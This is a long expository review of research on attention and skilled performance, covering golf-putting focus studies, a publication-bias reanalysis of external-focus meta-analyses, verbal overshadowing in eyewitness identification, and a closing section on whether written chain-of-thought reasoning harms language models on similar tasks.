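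The crossover fits the usual account of learning, in which beginners need to attend to the steps of a skill and experts no longer do. But Luan and Mirifar found an exception. They had 31 people practise sequences of three and six key presses. A tone sounded during each sequence, and afterwards people reported either which key press it had come with or its pitch. They carried out the sequences better when reporting the pitch, and did so throughout practice. On the usual account, beginners should have done better when attending to the keys. Early in practice, attending to the keys helped people select the right sequence faster, but that advantage disappeared. Luan and Mirifar conclude that the type of skill and the difficulty of the extra task probably matter too.

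### How attention changes a putt

A golfer can hit a ball further by making a longer stroke or by swinging faster over the same length. Experts mostly lengthen the stroke, while novices mostly swing faster. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, used this difference to study how attention affects an expert's stroke. Golfers putted from several distances and heard a tone during each stroke. They judged either the tone's pitch or whether it came nearer the start or the end of the part of the stroke in which it sounded.

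Experts putted least accurately when they judged the timing. Gray (2011), in *Links Between Attention, Performance Pressure, and Movement in Skilled Motor Action*, explains that their stroke length then depended less on the distance of the putt, while their stroke speed depended more on it. This shift statistically accounted for at least some of the lost accuracy. Attention seems to have made the experts control distance more as novices do, which is a more specific effect than general clumsiness.

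In a second experiment, the golfers had to stop mid-stroke if they heard a signal. Experts putted worse even when no signal came, and their strokes changed in the same way. They had to be ready to interrupt the stroke but did not have to report anything about it.

Gray thinks several other effects of attention are also a return to an earlier stage of learning. When batters are under pressure and seem to attend more to their swings, their timing becomes more variable. Dart throwers who attend to their throwing action vary their shoulder and elbow movements less. Gray explains these opposite changes by arguing that some variation spoils a movement and some is useful. A batter needs consistent timing, but a long jumper has to vary the last few strides to hit the take-off board. This makes sense, but researchers need to specify in advance which kind of variation a skill requires, or they could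 count any change as a return to novice performance. The putting result avoids this problem because earlier research had already established how experts and novices control distance.

### What experts would choose to attend to

Arsal and colleagues objected to the putting experiment because experts might choose something more useful to monitor. The same objection applies to the football experiment, since knowing which side of the foot last touched the ball does little to help a player dribble. By contrast, Toner and Moran's golfers, who putted no worse, were working on something they wanted to fix.

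Focusing on a normally helpful goal can also harm performance. In a second experiment by Jackson and colleagues, skilled footballers dribbled while concentrating on a process goal, which is something to do during the performance rather than a result to achieve. Earlier researchers had found that such goals had benefits, including greater confidence, but the players dribbled worse when the goal concerned their movements.

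In another experiment in Beilock's 2004 study, 20 novices and 20 experienced golfers putted under instructions either to take as long as they needed or to putt as quickly as possible, with no instructions about what to attend to. The experienced golfers took an average of 2.87 seconds when unhurried and 1.34 when hurried, and their putts finished closer to the target when they hurried, while novices did worse. If the experienced golfers had used the extra second and a half for helpful monitoring, hurrying should have harmed their putting. They may have been watching their strokes during that time, as Beilock suggests, but they could also have been worrying or reconsidering a putt that needed little planning.

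In *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007), highly skilled players batted best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat, rather than to their hands, the bat or irrelevant tones, so distraction is not always best for experts. Beilock and colleagues also accept that some kinds of attention may help experts. They suggest that thinking about plans and results may help partly by keeping an expert from attending to the steps of a movement. This is close to the Mesh account, in which thought mainly contributes to strategy. The remaining disagreement is about whether experts can usefully monitor the movement itself.

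### Internal and external focus

Gabriele Wulf has argued since 1998 that people perform better when they attend to the intended effect of their movements (an external focus) than when they attend to the movements themselves (an internal focus). In Wulf's first experiments, people learned to use a ski simulator better when they focused on its wheels rather than their feet. They also learned to balance on a platform better when they focused on markers attached to it.

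Wulf and colleagues explain this with the "constrained action hypothesis". When people focus on a movement, they try to control it consciously, which interferes with the automatic processes that would otherwise coordinate it. Focusing on the movement's effect leaves those processes undisturbed. Measurements of muscle activity seem to support this. In a study Gray describes, people shooting basketball free throws were more accurate and used their biceps and triceps less when they focused on the basket than when they focused on the movement of their wrist.

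Wulf and Beilock broadly agree about experts but disagree about beginners. Wulf and Lewthwaite (2010) maintain that an external focus also helps novices reach a higher level of skill sooner, whereas Beilock thinks novices need to attend to the steps. Their experiments don't directly conflict, because they make different comparisons. A novice footballer might dribble better when attending to her foot than when listening for a word, and better still when attending to the path of the ball.

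It is also unclear whether Beilock's golfers had an internal or an external focus. Beilock and colleagues describe their skill-focused condition as much like Wulf's internal focus, but the golfers attended to the club head. Wulf's research normally treats the club as an external focus because it isn't part of the body. By that definition, an external focus made experienced golfers putt worse.

A focus far from the body may work better than one close to it. In one cricket experiment, experienced batters focused on their hands, the bat or the flight of the ball. Zang, Guo and Wang (2025), in *The farther, the better*, combined 20 trials with 497 participants and found that a distant external focus was better than a near one or an internal one. Perhaps focusing on the club head didn't protect the golfers' performance because it was too close to their own movements.

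### Why two analyses of the same studies disagree

By 2021 there were enough experiments on internal and external focus for a large meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, found that an external focus was better at every age and level of skill. Wulf was one of the researchers. They measured its benefit with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much people vary:

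g = J × (difference between the averages) / (pooled standard deviation)

J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for two groups with N people in total. Suppose ten golfers who focus on the ball leave it an average of 20 cm from the target, and ten who focus on their wrists leave it an average of 23 cm away. If the standard deviation in each group is 10 cm, the raw difference is 0.3 standard deviations, J is 0.96 and g is 0.29.

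An external focus improved performance by 0.26 standard deviations over an internal focus while people were following the instruction, across 73 studies. The benefit on a later retention test was 0.58 standard deviations, across 40 studies. If scores are normally distributed, this retention benefit means that a random person who learned with an external focus has about a 66% chance of beating a random person who learned with an internal one.

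McKay, Corson and colleagues reanalysed these data in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* (2024) and estimated effects of 0.01 for performance and 0.15 for retention. An effect of 0.15 would reduce the 66% chance to about 54%. The table shows all five of their comparisons. The last column shows how many times better the models without an average effect predicted the data than the models with one.

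| Outcome | g from Chua and colleagues | Corrected g from McKay and colleagues (95% credible interval) | Evidence for no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.26 | 0.01 (0 to 0.17) | 5.75 |
| Retention | 0.58 | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.74) | 1.3 |
| Transfer to a changed task | 0.58 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.62) | 1.8 |
| Muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 (−0.35 to 0.69) | 2.1 |
| Distant or near external focus | 0.22 | −0.01 (−0.38 to 0.30) | 3.8 |

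The estimates differ because Chua and colleagues used a random-effects model for their main results. This model allows the true effect to differ between studies, but it assumes that the published studies are a fair sample of all the results researchers obtained. That assumption is wrong if researchers and journals prefer results that favour an external focus.

If focus made no difference and many teams each tested 20 people with an external focus and 20 with an internal focus, about half the teams would find a benefit of external focus by chance, and the rest would find the opposite. If every favourable result were published but only a fifth of the others were, the published studies would show an average benefit of about 0.17 standard deviations, even if nobody had faked any data.

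Chua and colleagues checked for publication bias by discarding the statistically significant results in favour of external focus and averaging the rest. They still found a benefit, and concluded that no amount of such bias could explain the effect away. But the check works only if journals are equally likely to publish any of the remaining results. In the imaginary example, the average would still be about 0.14 after removing the significant results, because weak results in favour would be more likely to be published than results against.

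A selection model tries to estimate what is missing. If f(g) describes how often each result would occur, and w(g) is the chance that such a result gets published, then the published results should follow

f(g)w(g) / ∫ f(x)w(x) dx

If every result has the same chance of publication, w cancels out and the published results are representative. If w jumps at the threshold for statistical significance, the literature will have too many results just past the threshold and too few just short of it. The model uses such imbalances to estimate w and the true effect together. McKay and colleagues used six versions of the model with different thresholds, some of which allowed for a preference for results in the expected direction.

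They also used two models that look at the size of the studies. Small studies give imprecise results, so they need a large effect to reach significance, and publication bias should make them look more impressive than big ones. These models fit a line or a curve to the relationship and estimate what a perfectly precise study would find:

g = μ + β × SE  or  g = μ + β × SE²

SE is the standard error, a measure of imprecision, and μ is the corrected effect. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.4 average an effect of 0.5, and studies with a standard error of 0.2 average 0.25. The straight line then gives a corrected effect of zero, but the curve gives 0.17.

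Since nobody knows which kind of bias affected the literature, McKay and colleagues averaged over 36 models. These covered every combination of nine bias options (the eight bias models and no bias), an average effect or none, and real variation between studies or none. Before looking at the data, they assigned a 50% probability to an average effect and a 50% probability to bias. They then raised or lowered each model's weight according to how well it predicted the data. The best models overall had publication bias, variation between studies and no average effect.

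The corrected retention result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no benefit. Models without an effect predicted the retention data only 1.3 times better than models with one, which moves even odds to about 57% against 43%. The overall estimate of 0.15 averages across both kinds of model. Since the models without an effect contribute zero, those with an effect must put it at about 0.35. The evidence of bias is also much weaker for retention, where models with bias predicted the data only about six times better than models without it, compared with more than 160,000 times better for performance.

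McKay and colleagues say that they may have corrected too much, and that they have undermined the evidence for Wulf's theory without refuting the theory. But there are good reasons to take the correction seriously. No team in the data set had preregistered its study by publicly fixing its plans in advance. Research on two related ideas in Wulf's theory, that people learn better when they have choices and when they expect to succeed, also shows signs of strong reporting bias. McKay and colleagues recommend that laboratories run larger studies together, and that journals agree, before anyone knows the results, to publish them.

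Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, analysed the same evidence and estimated that contrary effects, weighted by size, make up about 7% of the total for performance and 18% for transfer. These figures are probably too low if researchers tended not to publish contrary results, since the analysis starts from published ones.

### What a near-zero average means for experts

The effect of attentional focus on performance may vary widely between situations, even though its average is near zero. McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.40 around an average of 0.01. If those effects follow a normal distribution, an external focus would be better by more than 0.2 in about 32% of situations, and an internal focus by more than 0.2 in about 30%. Some of this variation may come from differences in method or errors in the data, but an individual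 expert could still gain or lose substantially from changing focus.

The evidence conflicts on whether skill level explains the variation. Chua and colleagues found that skill level made no difference. *Attentional Focus Instructions Do Not Affect Choice Reaction Time* cites a study in which an external focus helped highly skilled golfers and an internal focus helped less skilled ones. Zang and colleagues found that a distant focus worked better than a near one for experienced performers, but not significantly so for novices. Their result warrants caution because the corrected estimate for the same comparison in the earlier data was −0.01.

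The reanalysis also does not settle whether attending to one's movements harms an expert. Most of the studies compared an internal focus with an external one, so a difference of zero could mean that both are harmless or that both do equal harm. An experiment that compares attending to the foot with listening for a word would not have qualified for the meta-analysis, so the golf and football results still stand, and several teams have found something similar. But those experiments were small, and if journals favoured striking results there too, the true harm is probably smaller than the published estimates.

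Experts may also ignore the instructions. A basketball player told to think about her wrist may keep thinking about the basket, and researchers have no validated way to check. If many players do this, experiments will underestimate the difference between the two kinds of focus.

Automatists once cited the benefit of external focus as a general result, found in tasks from balance to basketball, that seemed to show that conscious control interferes with performance, but they can no longer rely on it. This does little to support cognitivists, though, because an expert who performs just as well when told to think about her wrist may not normally think about it at all.

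## Whether describing an experience or a skill impairs it

The golfers in the attention experiments thought about their strokes while making them, but people also talk about their skills between performances, as a coach does when explaining a stroke. If talking alone made the next performance worse, divided attention during the movement could not be the whole explanation. Psychologists use the term "verbal overshadowing" for a decline in recognition or performance after someone puts a hard-to-describe experience or skill into words. Most of the evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses.

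### Describing a bank robber

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short video of a bank robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half the viewers then wrote a detailed description of the robber's face, while a control group listed American states and their capitals. Everyone looked at eight photographs and tried to pick out the robber. Of the 44 people who had described him, 17 chose correctly (39%), compared with 28 of the 44 who had not (64%).

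In another of their experiments, people wrote the description straight after the video and saw the lineup after a ten-minute break. This time 49% of those who had described the robber chose him, compared with 71% of the control group.

These results were surprising because going over a memory usually strengthens it. Describing did no harm when people had to remember a spoken statement, which is already in words. Picturing the robber's face without describing it did no harm either. Describing something seems to impair memory of it when words capture it badly. A witness can write that a man had a thin nose and short hair, but can hardly describe how his features fit together.

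The samples were small, though, and later studies usually found a weaker effect. Meissner and Brigham combined the studies in 2001 and found an average drop of about 12 percentage points. In 2012 Gregory Francis argued that the published experiments included more significant results than such small samples should have produced, suggesting that some failures had gone unpublished.

### Thirty-one laboratories try again

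Alogna and colleagues (2014), in their *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories in ten countries. All teams used the original video and photographs and registered their plans in advance. The control group listed countries and their capitals instead of US states and their capitals, since few people outside the United States know the state capitals.

The organisers had meant to copy the version with the 20-minute delay, but they put the tasks in the wrong order. People described the robber straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. One of the laboratories noticed the mistake, and before anyone had analysed the first results, the organisers decided to repeat the experiment. Twenty-two of the laboratories ran it again in the intended order.

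When people described the robber at once, correct identifications fell by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). No single laboratory's result was precise enough to rule out zero, so anyone who only counted successes and failures would have concluded that there was no effect. When people described him after the delay, correct identifications fell by 16 points (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 laboratories found a drop.

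The following totals come from the laboratories' own counts and cover 3,729 people in the version without the delay and 2,055 in the version with it.

| | Chose the robber | Chose someone else | Said he was not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described him at once | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| Listed capitals at once | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Described him after 20 minutes | 38% | 25% | 37% |
| Listed capitals after 20 minutes | 54% | 25% | 21% |

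Schooler (2014) replied that the results clearly ruled out selective publication as the cause of the effect. That is fair for the delayed description, where the drop was two-thirds of the original one. But for the immediate description, the 1990 estimate of 22 points was more than five times too high. Daniel Simons, who edited the replication, told the Association for Psychological Science that earlier samples had been too small to measure the effect precisely (*First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*).

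### Why the delay might matter

Changing the order of the tasks changed two intervals at once. People who described the robber later had waited 20 minutes since seeing him, but they also went straight from the description to the lineup. Either interval could explain the larger drop, and which one it was matters to the police. If describing a culprit is more harmful after a delay, most witnesses are at risk, because they rarely give a description within seconds of the crime. But few are at risk if the harm fades soon after the description, since lineups rarely follow that quickly.

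In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues varied the wait before the description in two online experiments with 4,501 and 3,174 American adults. Describing the robber made no difference after 5 minutes and almost none after 10. The drop was 3 points after 11 minutes, 5 after 12.5, 8 after 14, 7 after 15 and 6 after 20. One comparison suggests that the wait between the description and the lineup matters less. The drop was about the same for people who waited 14 minutes and saw the lineup straight after writing as for people who waited 15 minutes and then solved puzzles for five minutes between writing and the lineup.

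Protzko and colleagues believe that memory becomes vulnerable quite suddenly, around 12 to 14 minutes. Their data show this less clearly than they suggest. The drop at 15 minutes was 6.5 points larger than at 10, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve with groups of this size. A gradual increase in vulnerability would also fit the results.

A delay matters partly because people write worse descriptions after it. In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes compared more than a thousand descriptions of the same robber. People who wrote immediately used more words that distinguished him from the other men in the photographs than those who wrote after a delay. They used about as many words that fitted all the men equally well, such as those for his age and build.

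The researchers then gave one description each to 128 students who had never seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Of the students given a description written immediately, 14% (about nine people) succeeded, compared with 3% (about two people) of those given a delayed one. With so few successes, the size of the difference is very uncertain. But a witness who relies on her own vague description could easily make the same kind of mistake.

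### Three explanations

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) compares three explanations of verbal overshadowing. The simplest is that the witness later remembers her description instead of the face. If she wrongly writes that the robber had a wide nose, she may look for a man with a wide nose. People recognise faces better afterwards if the experimenter has warned them to describe only details they are sure of, which supports this explanation. Wilson's finding about vague descriptions also fits it.

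However, describing a face doesn't seem to erase the visual memory of it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino's *Attenuating Verbal Overshadowing* cites one of the 1990 experiments, in which describing the face did less harm when people had to respond quickly. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had predicted this because they assumed that people consult the visual memory before the verbal one. On that view, the two memories compete, and a hurried witness has less time to be misled by the words.

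Evidence also suggests that the content of the description is not the whole problem. Flegal and Anderson (2008) point out in *Overthinking skilled motor performance* that less accurate descriptions often do no more harm than accurate ones. Describing a different face, or even a car, can also make people worse at recognising the robber's face, and mistakes about the robber's features can hardly explain that.

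Those results led to the idea that describing changes how people look at the lineup. People normally recognise a face as a whole, from the relations between its parts, but a description goes through the parts one at a time. A witness who has just written about eyes, noses and chins may go on examining faces feature by feature, which is a poor way to recognise them. This idea explains why describing a car could do harm. It also suggests that the effect should fade as people return to their usual way of looking. That prediction fits the small effect found when the lineup came 20 minutes after the description, but it fits less well with Protzko's comparison, where five minutes of puzzles made no difference.

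Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that trying to describe a face shows witnesses how little they can say about it, which makes them less willing to pick anyone from a lineup. In the replication, people who had described the robber were more likely to say that he was not in the lineup. If caution is the whole explanation, describing him may not have harmed their memory of his face.

### Worse memory or greater caution

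Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, object that neither the original experiments nor the replication can distinguish worse memory from greater caution, because the robber was in every lineup. Such lineups measure how often witnesses identify a guilty person (the hit rate), but not how often they would identify an innocent suspect.

Signal detection theory explains why both rates matter. In the simplest case, a witness sees one photograph and says whether it shows the culprit. Every face feels familiar to some degree, and the culprit's face feels more familiar on average. Suppose that the familiarity of innocent faces follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the culprit's has the same spread and a mean of d′. The witness says yes when the familiarity exceeds some threshold c. If Φ is the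 cumulative normal distribution, the rates of hits (H) and false identifications (F) are

H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c)

If z is the inverse of Φ, subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

d′ measures how well the witness can tell the culprit from other people, regardless of how cautious she is. A higher threshold lowers both H and F without changing d′, while a worse memory lowers d′.

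Suppose witnesses who give no description identify the culprit 54% of the time and an innocent suspect 20% of the time. Then d′ = 0.10 + 0.84 = 0.94. Among witnesses who give a description, hits fall to 38%, as they did in the replication. The conclusion depends on how the rate of false identifications changes, which the replication could not measure.

| | Hits | False identifications | d′ | Hits per false identification |
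|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 54% | 20% | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| Description, if memory gets worse | 38% | 20% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Description, if caution increases | 38% | 11% | 0.92 | 3.5 |

If false identifications stay at 20%, describing the culprit has seriously impaired the witness's ability to recognise him. If they fall to about 11%, her memory is almost as good as before, but she has raised her threshold from 0.84 to about 1.23.

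The last column matters most to a court. Alogna and colleagues wrote that if describing a culprit substantially impairs recognition, courts should give less weight to identifications by witnesses who had described him. Mickes and Wixted reply that a cautious witness identifies fewer people but is more often right when she does. In Clare and Lewandowsky's experiment, hits fell from 80% to 63% after a description, but the estimated rate of false identifications also fell, from 13% to 8%. An identification by someone who had described the culprit was therefore slightly better evidence than one by someone who had not. This could happen even if describing the culprit harmed memory, provided the witness became cautious enough to make up for it. Mickes and Wixted advise psychologists to test lineups with an innocent suspect before telling the courts anything.

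Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) describe the same danger in other fields that measure how well people distinguish two kinds of thing. If a measure mixes up accuracy and bias, repeating the experiment many times makes the result more precise but no easier to interpret.

If describing the robber only made people more cautious, those who still picked someone should be right more often, because they would pick only when a face felt very familiar. In the replication, 69% of those who picked someone after describing the robber at once were right, compared with 68% in the control group. When the description was delayed, 61% were right, compared with 69% in the control group. Caution can explain the small effect of an immediate description, but the larger effect of a delayed one seems to involve worse memory as well.

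### Lineups without the robber

Wilson and colleagues tested this directly by leaving the robber out of half the lineups. They ran four experiments with the original video and nearly 4,000 people in total. Two experiments used lineups of six photographs, and two used "showups", in which the witness sees a single photograph. The table gives the rates for people who had described the robber, with the control group's in brackets.

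| | Hits | False identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Lineup, described at once | 52% (49%) | 9% (11%) |
| Lineup, described after 20 minutes | 38% (62%) | 7% (9%) |
| Showup, described at once | 57% (65%) | 18% (29%) |
| Showup, described after 20 minutes | 43% (68%) | 17% (25%) |

Describing the robber immediately did not reliably affect people's ability to tell him from other men. In the showups, it lowered correct identifications by 8 percentage points and false identifications by 11, which suggests that people had become more cautious. Describing him after the delay made people more cautious and worse at recognising him. In those showups, the calculated d′, a measure of the ability to tell him from other men, was 0.78 for people who had described him and 1.14 for those who had not.

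The witnesses' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than whether they had written a description. In the delayed lineup experiment, high-confidence identifications of a suspect were right 91% of the time after a description and 95% of the time without one, which is not a reliable difference. In the delayed showup experiment, they were right 87% of the time in both groups.

Protzko and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by excluding everyone who had said the robber was not in the lineup, but their results were less consistent. With a 15-minute wait, describing the robber still made the remaining participants less accurate. With a 20-minute wait and five minutes of writing it did not, although Wilson and colleagues found worse memory using a very similar procedure. Wilson and colleagues' result deserves more weight because Protzko and colleagues used a cruder method, with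 no lineups that left the robber out.

### People without mental images

If verbal overshadowing happens because words compete with a mental picture, it should not affect people who have no mental pictures. In *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024) tested 61 people with aphantasia, who lack visual imagery, and 70 people without the condition. Describing what they had seen impaired recognition in the comparison group but not in the aphantasia group, where it may have helped. Part of this apparent benefit came from the aphantasia group's poorer memory when they had not described anything.

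Monzel and colleagues suggest either that people with aphantasia have no visual image for words to interfere with, or that describing doesn't change how they process what they see. They accept that they can't rule out a difference in caution. The sample is also small for showing that there is no effect. If 61 people were split evenly between describing the robber and listing capitals, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect in the replication.

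In *When words paint the picture*, Kleider-Offutt and Meacham (2026) consider this question for police lineups. They reason that witnesses with aphantasia, who can't picture a face, may rely on words to remember it, so describing the face could help them recall it. People with aphantasia can still recognise faces, so recognising something does not require a conscious image of it.

### Wine, mushrooms and puzzles

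In 1996 Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler compared people who did not drink wine, people who drank it but had no training, and trained experts. Everyone tasted a red wine, and some then described it while others did an unrelated verbal task. Later, everyone tried to pick out the same wine from several others. Describing the wine made only the untrained drinkers worse at recognizing it.

Melcher and Schooler concluded that describing an experience does harm when people can perceive differences better than they can talk about them. This is true of regular wine drinkers without training, who can taste that two wines differ but have few words for the difference. People who don't drink wine are poor at both tasting and describing differences, and trained experts are good at both.

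Wine drinkers and wine experts differ in many other ways, so in 2004 Melcher and Schooler took people who knew little about mushrooms and trained them to recognise them. Some practised perceiving the differences between mushrooms, while others learned concepts for classifying them. After the training, describing a mushroom impaired recognition only in people who had the perceptual training. This is better evidence than the wine study because the experimenters decided which training each person received.

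Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks extended the idea to problem solving in 1993. Some puzzles can be solved in steps that a person can report, while others, such as turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three of them, need a sudden insight. Putting their thoughts into words made people worse at the insight puzzles but not at the step-by-step ones. The researchers took this to mean that insight depends partly on processes that people can't report.

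A later experiment by Ken Gilhooly and colleagues casts doubt on that interpretation. They gave 80 people insight and non-insight problems, some verbal and some spatial, and had half the people think aloud. Thinking aloud impaired performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on others. Words may be poorly suited to spatial problems, such as working out where to move a coin, whether or not the solution comes suddenly.

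### Golfers who wrote about their putting

Flegal and Anderson tested whether describing a movement could impair it in the same way. They recruited 80 golfers and divided them by their usual scores. The better half averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes and the others 54.6. Each golfer putted from 183 cm until they had sunk three putts in a row. For the next five minutes, half of the golfers wrote down everything they could remember about how they had putted, while the others rated words unrelated to golf. Then they all tried to sink three in a row again.

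Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many putts as those who had rated words, which brought them down to the level of the weaker golfers. Describing did not measurably affect the weaker golfers, and if anything helped them slightly. The better and weaker golfers' descriptions were similar in length and content, so the difference does not seem to come from what they wrote.

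Needing twice as many putts does not mean putting half as well. If a golfer makes each putt with probability p, and one putt doesn't affect the next, the average number needed for three in a row is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

This comes to about 7 for a golfer who makes two-thirds of her putts and 14 for one who makes half, so a fall from 67% to 50% would be enough to double the number. The count also depends heavily on luck. Its standard deviation is about 12 for a golfer who makes half her putts, and there were only 20 golfers in each group, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger than the observed one.

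Flegal and Anderson offer several explanations. Recalling facts about a skill may temporarily suppress the brain systems that carry it out. Describing the stroke may break it back into separate steps, as in Masters's theory of reinvestment. Or it may leave golfers paying attention to what they have just described. If so, the harm would come from self-monitoring during the next putts, and the experiment would add little to those in which golfers attended to the club. Greater caution, which can lead a witness to decline to choose, is an unlikely explanation because a golfer cannot decline to putt.

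Later evidence is mixed. According to the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, researchers in Italy found a similar effect in gymnastics. A French team had 80 beginners practise 160 putts, half starting far from the hole and half close to it. Those who started far away missed more often and came up with more ideas about how to putt. Some of each group then wrote about their putting for three minutes. When everyone moved to a new distance, writing reduced the improvement of those who had started far away but had no reliable effect on the others.

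Flegal and Anderson's result would predict otherwise. Beginners should have little skill they can't put into words, and those who learned with few errors and few rules should have been more vulnerable. But the harm did not differ reliably between the two groups of beginners, so the experiment doesn't establish the opposite pattern either. In another experiment, golfers of high and low skill putted as well while thinking aloud as they did in silence, even when they had to explain their thoughts.

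### From witnesses to experts

Recognising faces is like an expert skill in that nearly everyone has practised it since infancy, does it quickly and can't explain how. Verbal overshadowing also seems weaker for faces of other races, which people usually have less practice recognising. For this reason, Alogna and colleagues analysed only White participants' attempts to identify a White robber.

The eyewitness studies are also good evidence of tacit knowledge. In the replication, half of the witnesses who wrote a description of the robber immediately could still pick him out of eight photographs 20 minutes later. Students who had only such a description picked him out 14% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The witnesses evidently knew a great deal about his face that they had not managed to write down.

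The evidence that describing an experience or a skill impairs it is harder to apply to experts. A witness sees the robber once, for less than a minute, and never learns whether she remembers him correctly, whereas an expert golfer has made the same stroke thousands of times and can correct herself after a bad putt because she sees where the ball goes. Flegal and Anderson's better golfers were also some way short of expert, since par for nine holes is usually 36.

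Their explanation assumes that better golfers have more skill than they can put into words. But better golfers may also be better at describing their skill, since they say more than weaker ones both when thinking aloud and when explaining putting in general. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson said that professionals with a lot of practice talking about their skill might be less susceptible to this impairment. If the wine study is a guide, describing a stroke should do the most harm to good amateurs who have never had to explain one, and rather little to professionals who also coach.

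## Whether written reasoning harms language models on similar tasks

Language models also put problems into words before acting on them. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on what is already in its context, so the chain of thought serves as a kind of external working memory. If a user asks for 17 × 24 and wants only the number, the model has to produce the digits without writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those results are in its context, and it only has to add them to get 408.

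Users first got language models to reason in writing by adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" to a question. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, and many models do so by default, often in text the user doesn't see. If putting things into words can make people worse at some kinds of task, it might also make models worse at them.

### Six tasks from psychology

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this with six tasks on which verbal thinking had harmed people's performance. They generated many new problems for each task and compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. For answers without it, they allowed at most ten tokens. These were 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Reasoning did serious harm on three of the tasks:

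| | Grammar, direct | Grammar, reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoning | Rounds to learn labels, direct | Rounds, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

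In the grammar task, a version of Reber's, each model received 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings broke the rules by a single letter, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored highest without reasoning, and its score fell the most with it. In one case it wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although nine of the 15 were shorter, and then rejected a correct string because it had only six.

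OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before every answer, scored 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same subset without reasoning. This is the largest drop in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for these three tasks, but the two models may differ in more than their reasoning. An appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which GPT-4o's own accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5% on 440 problems when it reasoned in writing. Most of the gap therefore appears even when the model stays the same.

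In the face task, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five others. All the faces fitted the same short description of features such as age, eye colour and hair, so such a description could not tell them apart. All six models did worse when they reasoned, though one model's drop could easily be chance. Unlike the witnesses to the bank robbery, the models still had the first picture in their context, so reasoning can't have made them forget it.

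In the third task, the model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes, going through the list repeatedly and getting feedback after each guess. Whether a vehicle suited a cold or a warm climate predicted its class eight times out of ten. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, so the model could look up the answer it had been given for that plate. With reasoning, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct answers out of ten, as if it were still applying the climate rule and getting the exceptions wrong. In Logan's terms, it kept using a general method when it could have retrieved a stored answer.

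### Where the human result did not carry over

The other three tasks gave mixed results. In one, models judged whether two statements could both be true, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at this after trying to explain how both could be true. On one set of statements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% without written reasoning to 93.9% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.

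Another task asked how much water a glass would need to start pouring at the same angle as a glass of a different shape. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Written reasoning made no significant difference to any of the five models, which scored between 31% and 42% on four-option questions.

The last task was to pick the best of four flats from a long list of their features. People chose worse when they deliberated after seeing 48 statements for four seconds each. The models were given more than six times as many statements, all of which stayed in their context. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50% to 62% on the hardest choices and from 81% to 95% on the easiest. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

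Liu and colleagues attribute these results to differences between models and people. Models are trained on a great deal of logic, which the people in the original experiment had not studied. Models have also never tilted a glass, so they have no physical intuition for verbal reasoning to disrupt. And they don't have to hold the features of a flat in a small working memory. These explanations are plausible, but better memory should also have helped with the faces and the vehicles, where all the information the model needed was still in its context, so memory alone can't explain why some tasks showed harm and others didn't.

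To check whether they had been lucky in choosing tasks, the researchers compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set had as large an average drop in performance. This supports using psychology to look for failures, but less strongly than it appears, because the 50 results came from only six tasks and one badly affected task contributes up to nine of them.

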